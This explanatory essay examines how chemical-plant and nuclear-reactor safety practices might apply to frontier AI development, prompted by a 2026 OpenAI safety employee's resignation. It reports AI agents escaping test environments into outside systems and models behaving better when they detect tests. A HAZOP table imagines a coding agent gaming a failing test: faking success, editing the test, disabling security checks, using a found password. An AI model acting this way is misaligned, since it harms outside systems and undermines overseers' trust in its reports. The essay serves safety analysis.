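# Applying process-safety and nuclear-safety practices to advanced AI development

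## What is being proposed, and the terms it uses

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with rare, very large accidents, such as explosions, toxic clouds and reactor meltdowns. Chemical companies and nuclear operators have spent decades developing practices to keep such accidents rare. In 2026, AI agents (models that take actions on computers over many steps toward a goal) broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. People inside and outside the AI industry then argued that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should work the way chemical and nuclear plants do.

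David Robinson made the case in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay *The Atlantic* published on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He had also helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which the company tests models for dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards they need.

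Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means putting a system into use, watching for problems, and strengthening the safeguards when they appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main criticism, that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

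A developer that improves its safeguards by studying failures must have some to study, so it almost follows logically that failures will occur. Most software companies readily accept this because their failures are small and an engineer can fix them within a week. The argument depends mostly on the empirical claim that failures will grow in scale. If that claim is right, at some point a single failure will do more harm than the lessons from it can make up for. According to the summary in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson gave the example of agents that work like ransomware gangs, never sleep, and lock up hospitals.

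As evidence, he pointed out that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. He thought such mistakes were typical of the industry and blamed "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" (Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). He also gave reasons to doubt that OpenAI would catch the next problem in time. The industry has only coarse measures of how well a model's behaviour matches human values, and models are getting better at detecting tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over into use.

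Robinson wanted AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports" instead, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake cannot open the way to disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes the line that gives the proposal its edge: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." (Robinson added that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.)

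The proposal is a direction more than a plan. A nuclear plant's practices concern pumps, valves and licensed staff, so somebody has to work out what each would mean for a training run, and people dispute whether they fit AI at all. Although Robinson holds up two of the most heavily regulated industries as models, he wrote that the debate has to get past particular rules and new laws to the culture inside the companies. But his account of why he left suggests that culture will not change unaided. He and his colleagues were sprinting too hard to consider big changes, let alone make them, and he concluded that stronger incentives from outside were a big part of the answer. The outside incentive on offer that week was weak, a non-binding pledge on safety controls that, according to Bot Mutiny, AI executives had just signed after meeting President Trump.

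OpenAI answered through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Pusateri also listed changes under way:

- tighter security in research and testing environments
- training that teaches models to do tasks responsibly as well as complete them
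- more work with third-party evaluators
- better real-time monitoring, to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training

The claim about holding models back had some basis. That same week, as Constantin notes, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests, and The News International adds that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models. So the company can hold models back and has done so. Better monitoring is a weaker answer to Robinson. Catching bad behaviour sooner is useful because it limits the damage from each round of trial and error, but the company is still finding problems after they occur.

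### Large accidents and everyday injuries

Everyday workplace safety deals with injuries that happen often enough for a manager to count. At a fuel depot where a pipeline fills a large tank with petrol, for example, a worker may slip on the tank's stairs or crush a finger in a valve. This year's count of such injuries is a fair guide to next year's, and handrails, gloves and training reduce it.

The tank may also overflow. The spilled petrol evaporates into a heavy vapour that spreads along the ground, and if a spark ignites it, the explosion can wreck buildings well beyond the fence. Process safety means preventing accidents like this. The injury count is nearly useless as a measure of it, because precautions that reduce injuries, such as handrails, don't stop tanks from overflowing.

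A clean record does not help much either. Suppose one depot has a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion each year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first has about an 82% chance of going twenty years without an explosion (0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times), and the second about a 99.8% chance. A manager whose depot has gone twenty years without an explosion can't tell from that record which of the two it is. Process-safety engineers therefore study the equipment and its protections directly instead of waiting for accidents to count.

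AI systems also fail in both ways. Like slips on a wet stair, a chatbot's invented citations are frequent, visible, and do little harm each time. Iterative deployment is a good way to reduce such failures. An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers is more like the overflowing tank. Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI tries to prevent this second kind of failure with methods that work for the first. The distinction is less clear for AI than at the depot, since the same flaw in a model may produce a trivial false report one day and a serious one the next.

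### Hazard, barrier and defence in depth

A hazard is a condition that can lead to serious harm if nothing stops it. At the depot, the hazard is a lot of petrol in one place, with more arriving. The hazard exists even when nothing is broken, because the depot's business is holding petrol. The owner can reduce it, for example by using smaller tanks, but can't remove it and still have a depot. The same is true of an AI agent that is good at finding flaws in software, because the skill that lets it repair a network also lets it break into one.

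A barrier, or layer of protection, is anything that can by itself stop a hazard from becoming an accident, or limit the damage. The depot might have these:

- an operator who watches the level gauge and closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full
- an automatic switch, with its own sensor, that closes a second valve if the petrol rises too high
- a wall around the tank that keeps spilled petrol from spreading
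- open ground between the tank and the nearest houses

An alarm does not meet that definition "by itself", because it stops nothing unless someone hears it and acts. The alarm, a person who hears it and a valve that the person can close in time together make up one barrier. An engineer who counts them as three overestimates the depot's protection. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that flags an agent's suspicious behaviour if nobody reads the flags until the next morning.

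Defence in depth is the use of several successive barriers, so that no single failure causes an accident. If the gauge on a petrol tank sticks at half full during filling, the operator will let the petrol keep flowing, but an automatic switch will still close the valve. If the switch fails too, a wall around the tank will hold the spilled petrol, though vapour will still rise from it. This protection depends on keeping the barriers separate. If the switch were wired to the operator's gauge and the gauge stuck, the operator would not know to stop the flow and the switch would not close the valve. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

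Robinson's phrase "layers of redundancy" mixes two ideas that safety engineers distinguish, redundancy and defence in depth. Redundancy means having more than one component or barrier that can do the same safety job, such as two automatic switches on one tank. Defence in depth also includes barriers that do different jobs in sequence, such as a switch to prevent spills and a wall to contain them.

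### Where an accident could begin

These terms need some translation before they can be applied to AI. At the depot, the plant is the tank with its pipes, valves and instruments, the operator is the person at the controls, and a release is an escape of petrol. Software companies call a launch a "release", so here "public release" means a launch and "release" alone means an escape.

In training, the first stage, a developer runs a learning algorithm on thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In later phases of training, the model practises tasks, often with real software tools, and the algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour earned a high score. The model may therefore be acting on computers before anyone has finished finding out what it can do. An accident could start if the model's actions affect systems beyond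 the training machines, if someone steals the weights, or if training instils a bad tendency that nobody notices until much later.

Evaluation follows training, though developers also test models during training. To learn whether a model can break into a computer network, testers have to let it try, sometimes with its safeguards off, and the hazard is greatest during such tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that the failure Robinson held against OpenAI, its AI going rogue, happened during testing. An evaluation can also go wrong by giving a reassuring result for a dangerous model. The depot is a poor guide to this problem because, unlike petrol, a model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test.

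Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. Employees give agents jobs such as writing code and running experiments, along with access to the company's machines. Those machines may hold the software that monitors the agents or trains their successors, so an error at this stage can weaken a barrier or carry over into the next model.

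After public release, people use the model in settings that the developer never tried. Customers connect agents to their email, files and payment accounts, and some people will want help with crimes. A developer can still switch the model off if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but not if the weights have been published, because anyone can keep a copy.

Updates after release look the most routine. A developer can replace the model's weights, rewrite its standing instructions, connect another tool or loosen a filter while the service keeps running. Each of these changes produces a system that the earlier tests did not cover.

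| Stage | Plant | Operator | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The chips, the practice environments and the unfinished model | The team that runs the training and can stop it | Actions on outside systems; theft of the weights |
| Evaluation | The test environment with the model inside it | Testers, from the company or outside it | Actions beyond the test environment |
| Internal deployment | The company's own network, code and research machines | Employees who delegate work, and agents that direct other agents | Damage to company systems, including monitors and later models; actions on outside systems |
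| Public release | The developer's servers and every account that customers connect | The developer's staff on duty, and customers | Harm in customers' systems; help for criminals; with published weights, the model itself |
| Updates after release | The live service, in the middle of a change | Engineers who make and approve the change | The same harms, from a combination that nobody may have tested |

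The operators listed under internal deployment are harder to separate from the hazard than those at the depot, where the operator is a person and the hazard is petrol. An AI agent that assigns or checks other agents' work does some of the operator's job, but it is also part of the hazard that the barriers have to hold.

### The practices and the question to ask of them

Plants prevent large accidents with a handful of practices, which overlap a good deal in daily work:

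- In hazard analysis, a team goes through a design part by part, asks what could go wrong and how badly, and decides how much of the risk is tolerable.
- Redundancy and layers of protection give the plant several barriers, which engineers try to keep independent enough that one event cannot disable them all.
- Testing starts before the plant does, proceeds in stages, and continues for as long as the plant runs, because a standby device can fail without anyone noticing.
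- Containment is a barrier that keeps the hazardous thing inside a boundary after other protections have failed, which for AI means isolating a model and its weights from outside systems.
- Rules on qualified operators and control of changes keep untrained people away from the controls and require a formal review before anyone alters equipment, procedures or staffing.
- Incident learning turns accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) into changes at the plant concerned and, when it works well, at its competitors' plants too.

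Each of these practices needs certain conditions to work, so adopting it is not enough. Hazard analysis requires people who understand the process well enough to say how it might fail. A review of changes requires an accurate description of the plant before the change. Chemical and nuclear plants meet such conditions for reasons that may have little to do with the practice, such as well-understood physics, equipment that stays the same for years, or an inspector with the power to shut the site. The questions for each practice are therefore what conditions it needs and whether AI development meets them.

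## How chemical plants and nuclear reactors came by their safety rules

Chemical companies and nuclear operators developed similar safety practices in different ways. Governments largely left chemical plants alone until accidents killed people, then wrote rules requiring the safeguards that had been missing. Nuclear technology was in government hands first, and companies could use it only under licence.

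### Chemicals and oil

European governments acted first. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers in 1974, and two years later a plant at Seveso, Italy, released dioxin, a long-lasting poison. In 1982 the European Economic Community adopted the Seveso Directive, which listed dangerous substances and set out to control the sites that handled them. Britain turned it into national law in 1984. According to Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, the British regulations only required companies to give the regulator certain information, not to show that their plants were safe.

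The worst accident in the history of the chemical industry came that December, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a liquid that boils at 39°C, is toxic to breathe, and gives off heat when it meets water. On the night of 2 December 1984 water got into a storage tank, and the temperature and pressure began to climb. The plant had four protections against what followed. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes the state of each:

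- Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but the plant had moved the equipment elsewhere.
- A scrubber should have neutralised the escaping vapour, but it was not running.
- A flare tower should have burned off the rest, but it was out of service because of a corroded pipe. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by the British safety regulator, adds that it had been out for about three months.
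- A water curtain was the last resort, but it was too small for a release of that size and had corroded too.

More than 40 tons of the chemical drifted over the poor neighbourhoods around the plant. Nobody knows how many people died. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000. The gap exists partly because nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town next door. The National Research Council puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800.

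Neglect was the common cause of the four protections' failure. One management had to maintain all of them, and it had cut staff and left safety inspectors' concerns unanswered. An engineer looking at the drawings might have thought the protections independent because they worked on different principles. The local government knew about some of the problems but did not press the company because it feared losing a large employer.

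To prevent a second Bhopal, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces in the United States, investigated every American producer and user of methyl isocyanate and found a gap in its own rules. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) explains that the existing standards covered workers' daily exposure to chemicals and the specifications of some equipment, but not the precautions that prevent a very large release. Then, in August 1985, Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, which had a similar design to Bhopal's, released toxic chemicals and injured 135 people. The company had just restarted production there after a pause prompted by Bhopal.

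After inspecting 40 chemical plants, OSHA concluded that more detailed equipment specifications would not make them safe and would tend to "freeze technology". It decided to regulate how companies managed their hazards instead. The same approach looks sensible for AI, because rules that named particular safeguards would probably go out of date even faster than similar rules for refineries.

The chemical industry was also writing down its own practices. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, and by 1989, before the next disaster, the center had published a guide with 12 elements of good management.

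On 23 October 1989, during routine maintenance on a reactor at a Phillips 66 plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, more than 85,000 pounds (about 39 tonnes) of flammable gas escaped through an open valve. It ignited within two minutes. According to OSHA's report to the President, *Implications for Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (1990), 23 people died and more than 130 were injured. (The preamble to OSHA's 1992 process-safety standard gives 24 deaths, but the investigation is the better source.) Audits by Phillips's own safety staff and outside consultants had already found unsafe conditions, but the company had largely ignored the findings. OSHA had no process-safety standard to enforce at the time, so it had to bring its main charges under employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe.

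The Labor Department, OSHA's parent, promised to hurry. OSHA published a draft standard in July 1990, and that November Congress made such a standard compulsory and laid down 14 things it had to contain. After two sets of hearings, nearly 4,000 pages of testimony and several more fatal explosions, OSHA issued the final version on 24 February 1992. Congress's list, in brief, requires a company to:

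1. keep written information on its chemicals, equipment and technology
2. assess the hazards, including past releases that could have been catastrophic
3. consult employees about those assessments and about accident prevention
4. set up a system for acting on what the assessments find
5. review the assessments and that system periodically
6. write operating procedures for every phase of operation
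7. train employees in them
8. inform and train contractors
9. train everyone for emergencies
10. check that equipment and spare parts match the design
11. maintain, inspect and test critical equipment
12. review safety before starting anything new or modified
13. manage changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities
14. investigate every incident that caused, or could have caused, a major accident

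The duty to act on findings would have covered the audits that Phillips ignored, and the duty to maintain critical equipment would have covered the idle flare at Bhopal. None of the fourteen requirements specifies how thick a pipe must be or how many valves a plant needs. This makes them adaptable, but it also means that a company can meet all of them on paper and still be dangerous.

Britain had meanwhile learned that its 1984 regulations did not cover offshore platforms. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988* reports that 167 people died, including 165 of the 226 on the platform and two on a rescue vessel. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them.

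Following one recommendation, the government moved safety from the UK energy department to a new division of the Health and Safety Executive in 1991, headed by Barrell. The energy department had overseen both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, Energy Voice notes. The safety budget was due to rise from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million four years later, and staff from about 100 to 400.

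Another recommendation was the safety case. Under 1992 regulations, a platform's operator must demonstrate that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The demonstration also needs the regulator's acceptance, a requirement that went further than the onshore rules. Barrell defended this, saying it would make no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. Parliament also protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job, reasoning that people who fear for their careers keep quiet about hazards.

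### Texas City and the wrong statistics

The American standard was thirteen years old when BP's Texas City refinery exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which Congress had created in the same 1990 act, spent two years finding out why.

Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid while the outlet valve, which should have been open, stayed closed. The level indicator showed the level falling, and the separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed into a 1950s vent stack that had no flare. Liquid shot out of the top, fell and evaporated, and the vapor caught fire, most likely from an idling pickup truck. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet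 to the equipment.

BP's managers could have foreseen the accident. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the indicator's range in over three quarters of the tower's start-ups. Eight serious releases had already come from the same vent system. BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three do not appear in any BP database. The company's written hazard analysis had listed overfilling the tower as not a credible scenario.

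The managers did watch the injury rate, which was very low. BP used injury figures in its plant goals, managers' contracts and bonuses, and it raised the site's bonuses despite three deaths there in 2004. The company later asked James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to lead an outside review of its five American refineries. That review, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, and that BP "was not alone in this practice". Similarly, the CSB found that OSHA's focus on sites with high injury rates drew attention away from rare, catastrophic accidents, and that few OSHA inspectors had the training for a full process-safety inspection. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at the refinery.

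AI developers' closest equivalent to an injury rate is a count of everyday failures, such as how often a model invents a fact or refuses a harmless request. A developer would be repeating BP's mistake if it took a drop in these failures as evidence that its agents would stay inside a test environment. Whether an agent gets out depends partly on network settings, stolen or leftover passwords, and whether anyone is watching the monitor, none of which is measured by the rate of invented facts.

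The comparison isn't exact. A developer can probably learn more from everyday measures than BP did from injury counts, because an agent that often oversteps minor permissions gives some evidence of how it would treat major ones. But BP's injury counts were at least accurate, whereas a model that recognises a test may, as Robinson warned, score better than it should.

Process-safety engineers adopted a practice that seems worth copying. They count events and lapses that directly affect safety barriers, including near misses (such as a tower that nearly overflowed) and overdue safety tasks. At Texas City, only 33 percent of the follow-up actions from process-safety incident investigations were resolved at the end of 2004. An AI developer could count an agent's blocked attempts to reach outside systems, the hours a monitor was down, and overdue security fixes. Most of this is already in a software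 company's logs. The refinery's control computer also recorded the tower's levels, but no manager looked at them, so a developer's managers would need to review the counts regularly.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power began as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of the technology to a new Atomic Energy Commission, whose first priority was weapons. A second act in 1954 let private companies build reactors for electricity if they obtained a licence. A power company therefore had to satisfy the government about safety before its reactor had caused any harm, which no American chemical company had to do.

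Distance was the first protection against reactor accidents. From 1950, the US Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers used a rule of thumb that the empty land around a reactor should have a radius, in miles, of one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. That is one mile for a 10,000-kilowatt test reactor, and 17 miles for a large modern plant producing about 3 million kilowatts of heat. No electricity company could buy that much land anywhere near its customers, so builders turned to engineered protections instead, including a strong building around the reactor.

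This reliance on successive protections is called defence in depth. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, trace its use in nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s. Research then revealed threats that nobody had anticipated. E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* describes one, an accident in which melted fuel would sink to the floor and breach the containment shell, the last barrier meant to contain it. Regulators later added a second strategy, probabilistic risk assessment, which uses reactors' operating data to estimate which emergencies are most likely. Defence in depth remained in use and grew to five levels over the following decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, lists the first four as prevention, control of abnormal operation, control of accidents within the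 design basis (the worst conditions that engineers built the plant to withstand), and control of accidents beyond the design basis. The fifth is emergency response outside the site.

| Level | Aim | What it might be at the petrol depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | A sound tank, a reliable gauge and a sensible filling plan |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | The operator notices the level rising too fast and slows the flow |
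| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | The automatic switch closes the second valve |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | The wall holds the spill while staff cover it with foam |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release | The fire service evacuates the nearest houses |

The IAEA says that dismissing off-site emergency plans, the fifth level of protection, "would be inconsistent with defence in depth", however well the first four levels should work. Greenpeace's *India's Nuclear Disaster Plans, Out-Dated and Inadequate* (2016) quotes this passage against the Indian authorities. An operator confident in the first four levels will still be tempted to skip the fifth. For AI, the fifth level may be the hardest to supply, because a developer can't build it alone. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the harm depends on whether the hospital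 can treat patients without them.

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues argued early on that AI developers should adopt defence in depth. They reasoned that the fields which use it share damaging failures, complex systems and uncertainty about what will go wrong, and that frontier AI has all three. For the details, though, they drew more on cybersecurity than on reactors, because cybersecurity practitioners are used to dealing with threats that keep changing.

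The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics called its rules too lax on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded it. The AEC tried to fix the conflict of interest internally by dividing the two functions in 1961 and moving them to separate locations in 1963, but both still answered to the same commissioners. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 with safety as its only job. Britain had the same conflict of interest in offshore regulation and did not remove it until after the Piper Alpha disaster.

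Five nuclear accidents each led regulators or operators to change their practices. A reactor caught fire at Windscale, in England, in 1957. A worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, two months after the NRC opened. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in 1979, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986, and a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan, in 2011. Veneau and colleagues, engineers at the French electricity company EDF, report that the lessons of Fukushima reinforced defence in depth.

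### What set the pace

Barrell wrote in 1992 that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government look hard at their rules. In the chemical and oil industries this was nearly always true. The deaths mostly added pressure to act on known problems. Phillips already had audit reports before the Pasadena accident, and BP had years of warnings before Texas City. The main exception is the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up after a decade of public argument rather than in response to a particular accident. Reform can therefore come before an accident, but this history gives no reason to expect that it will.

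Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, but in law they are closer to chemical plants before Bhopal. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and found that in those four industries government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the limit. AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves, with voluntary commitments to government. Nuclear operators developed their careful habits under an authority that could refuse them a licence, and it is uncertain whether those habits would take hold without one. The American chemical industry's experience is not encouraging, since it had its own 12 safety elements months before the Pasadena explosion.

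The rules also took years to arrive. Six years passed between the Seveso release and the directive named after it, four between Piper Alpha and the safety-case regulations, and more than seven between Bhopal and OSHA's standard. The five nuclear levels took decades to settle. Such delays mattered less for chemical plants than they would for AI, because a plant built in 1984 was still much the same in 1992. Seven years before Robinson's essay, OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. A rule that took that long to write would have to cover how companies manage hazards, as OSHA's did, to have any chance of fitting the technology in use when the rule took effect.

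### The pressure to loosen nuclear rules

Robinson and others hold up nuclear plants as a model for AI, but AI's demand for electricity has become an argument for relaxing the rules on those plants. President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC on 23 May 2025. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critical report for the AI Now Institute, links such changes to AI companies' hopes of obtaining 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028.

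The order directed the NRC to reconsider two principles that underlie its radiation limits. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, so even a very small dose carries some risk. The second, "as low as reasonably achievable", follows from the first. If every reduction in dose prevents some harm, an operator should keep reducing it until the effort becomes unreasonable. But if very small doses are harmless, money spent on reducing them further is wasted. Much of the dispute is therefore about the effects of very small doses, and researchers have great difficulty measuring those effects.

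According to the order, the NRC has guarded against remote risks without considering what is lost when reactors aren't built. Only two reactors that it approved after 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order set a deadline of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. It also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The argument has some merit. A regulator that hears about every accident but never about the power stations that didn't open will tend to be too cautious. Nuclear power also produces very little carbon dioxide, a benefit that Guerra and Khlaaf accept.

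They object that nobody has a tested replacement for the two principles, and that faster licensing could not deliver the electricity by 2028 anyway. Nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, a large conventional reactor supplies at most about one gigawatt, and only five of the small modular reactors that companies promote as a quicker option are operating worldwide. The second objection is a strong reply to the argument from AI, but a weaker one to the general case for cheaper nuclear power, which does not depend on that date.

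Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that the reforms reduce the regulator's independence while AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that would supply them. That would bring back part of the conflict of interest that Congress removed in 1974. And they object to plans by Microsoft and several nuclear companies to have language models draft licensing documents. In their view, the paperwork is meant to make engineers reason through why the plant is safe, and a generated document can look complete when nobody has done so. BP's staff had similarly ticked off a check they hadn't done on the tower that later overflowed.

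## Finding the hazards and deciding how much risk is tolerable

Engineers design each barrier against a particular hazard, so a hazard that nobody has identified usually gets no barrier. To avoid omissions like BP's at Texas City, process-safety engineers search a design methodically for hazards. Deciding how much of the risk they find is tolerable is harder, and only partly a matter for engineers.

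### Searching a design with guide words

The chemical industry's standard method for finding hazards is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, the British chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1960s after concluding that the quality of its safety reviews depended too much on who took part. Other chemical companies adopted it after the Flixborough explosion.

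A team that includes both designers and people who run the plant goes through the drawings together. The procedure, as the University of Idaho teaches it, is roughly this:

1. Choose one part of the process and write down what it should do.
2. Choose a property of that part, such as flow, pressure or level.
3. Combine the property with a guide word to get a deviation. NO and flow, for example, give "no flow".
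4. Work out what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it.
5. List the existing safeguards and judge whether they are adequate.
6. If they aren't, recommend a change.
7. Repeat with the next guide word, then the next property, then the next part.

NO means the intended thing doesn't happen at all, and MORE or LESS means it happens in the wrong amount. AS WELL AS means something extra happens, and OTHER THAN means something different happens instead.

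The Ministry of Defence guide uses the example of a tanker pumping fuel to another ship through a hose. NO FLOW could mean that somebody left a valve shut. The pump would then run dry and break, and might leak fuel that catches fire. The only safeguards were the crew's training and a stop button, so the guide recommends an automatic cut-out. Under REVERSE FLOW, it lists fuel siphoning back when a sailor disconnects the hose, which a non-return valve would stop. Under MORE FLOW, it lists a burst hose. The hose can take more than twice the pump's maximum pressure, but the guide still recommends a plan to contain a spill.

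That worksheet covers only flow. A team that went on to level would reach MORE LEVEL and find a worse problem, an overflowing tank. The receiving tank holds 20 cubic metres, so at 500 litres a minute it is full after 40 minutes, and the crew measures the level by hand. The accident at the petrol depot was also a tank overflow, and a team that discussed only flow could miss the hazard. The method works because it makes the team go through every combination, even though this is tedious.

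A HAZOP takes many experts a long time, needs detailed drawings, and considers only one failure at a time. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* advises waiting until the design is fairly firm. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the results become doubtful when the study's boundary is vague, and the number of deviations can become very large.

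### "Fix this failing test"

Haugen and Rausand note that engineers later extended HAZOP to software, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts it to systems with learned components. A small example shows how well it might work for an AI agent.

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "fix this failing test". A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the answer. The design intention is that the agent corrects the error in the software, so that the test passes because the software works, but the programmer mentioned only the test.

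| Guide word | What the agent does | Possible cause | What could follow | Safeguard to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Changes nothing and reports success | The test fails only now and then, and happened to pass | The error reaches customers | Run the test many times |
| MORE | Rewrites far more code than it needs to | The instruction set no limit | Nobody can review it all properly | Cap the size of a change |
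| LESS | Makes the software give the right answer for the tested case only | Training rewarded passing tests | The error survives out of sight | Keep some tests where the agent can't see them |
| AS WELL AS | Fixes the error and also switches off a security check | The check was slowing the test down | An attacker gets in | Require a second reviewer for security code |
| REVERSE | Changes the test to accept the wrong answer | Changing the test is easier | The test now protects the error | Make test files read-only |
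| OTHER THAN | Finds a password and alters the record of test results | The password was within reach | The agent has broken into another system | Remove passwords and block the network |

Several of these safeguards take almost no effort, and a programmer who skipped the exercise might have thought of two or three of them. The last row is the hardest to complete. For a petrol pipe, it would list only a few substances other than petrol, such as water, air and diesel. But an agent with a command line and a network connection can do most of what a programmer can do, so the team could keep adding to the row indefinitely. Removing permissions shortens the list, which is a good reason to restrict the agent before the analysis.

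The entries in the causes column are also less certain than they would be for a plant. An engineer can take a stuck valve apart to see why it stuck, but nobody can inspect a model's workings nearly as well, so a cause such as "training rewarded passing tests" is a guess.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear purpose and doesn't account for an adversary. They are probably right about a whole company of agents, but HAZOP still finds problems worth fixing in a single task with a stated intention.

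### Fault trees, event trees and the 1975 reactor study

A HAZOP lists hazards but doesn't show how failures combine or how likely they are, so engineers use two kinds of diagram for that.

An event tree starts with one failure and traces what could happen next. Suppose the gauge at the depot sticks while the tank is filling. Either the automatic switch closes the valve or it doesn't. If it doesn't, either the wall holds the petrol or it doesn't, and either the vapour meets a spark or it doesn't. Each path ends in an outcome, from a nuisance to an explosion.

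A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backward to its causes. "The switch does not close the valve" could happen because the sensor is dead OR the cable is broken OR the valve has jammed. When several things must go wrong together, the analyst joins them with AND. Given failure rates for sensors, cables and valves, the analyst can estimate how often the device will fail, even if it has never failed. These estimates go on the branches of the event tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of its outcome. Combining those chances with how much harm each outcome would do gives a probabilistic risk assessment.

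*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme. The Atomic Energy Commission badly needed such a method because its earlier estimates of reactor risk varied widely. In the mid-1960s, one calculation allowed for a major accident as often as once in 500 years of operation, while another implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident.

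The reactor maker General Electric later put the chance of a routine disturbance followed by a failed emergency shutdown at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, called this "nonsense". Other experts gave estimates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. One reason for the gap was common-cause failure, in which a single defect disables several parts at once, as had already happened to the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

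The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full attempt to do better. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and put the uncertainty in their probabilities at about a factor of five either way. They calculated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people at any of 100 reactors would be about as likely as a meteorite killing that many.

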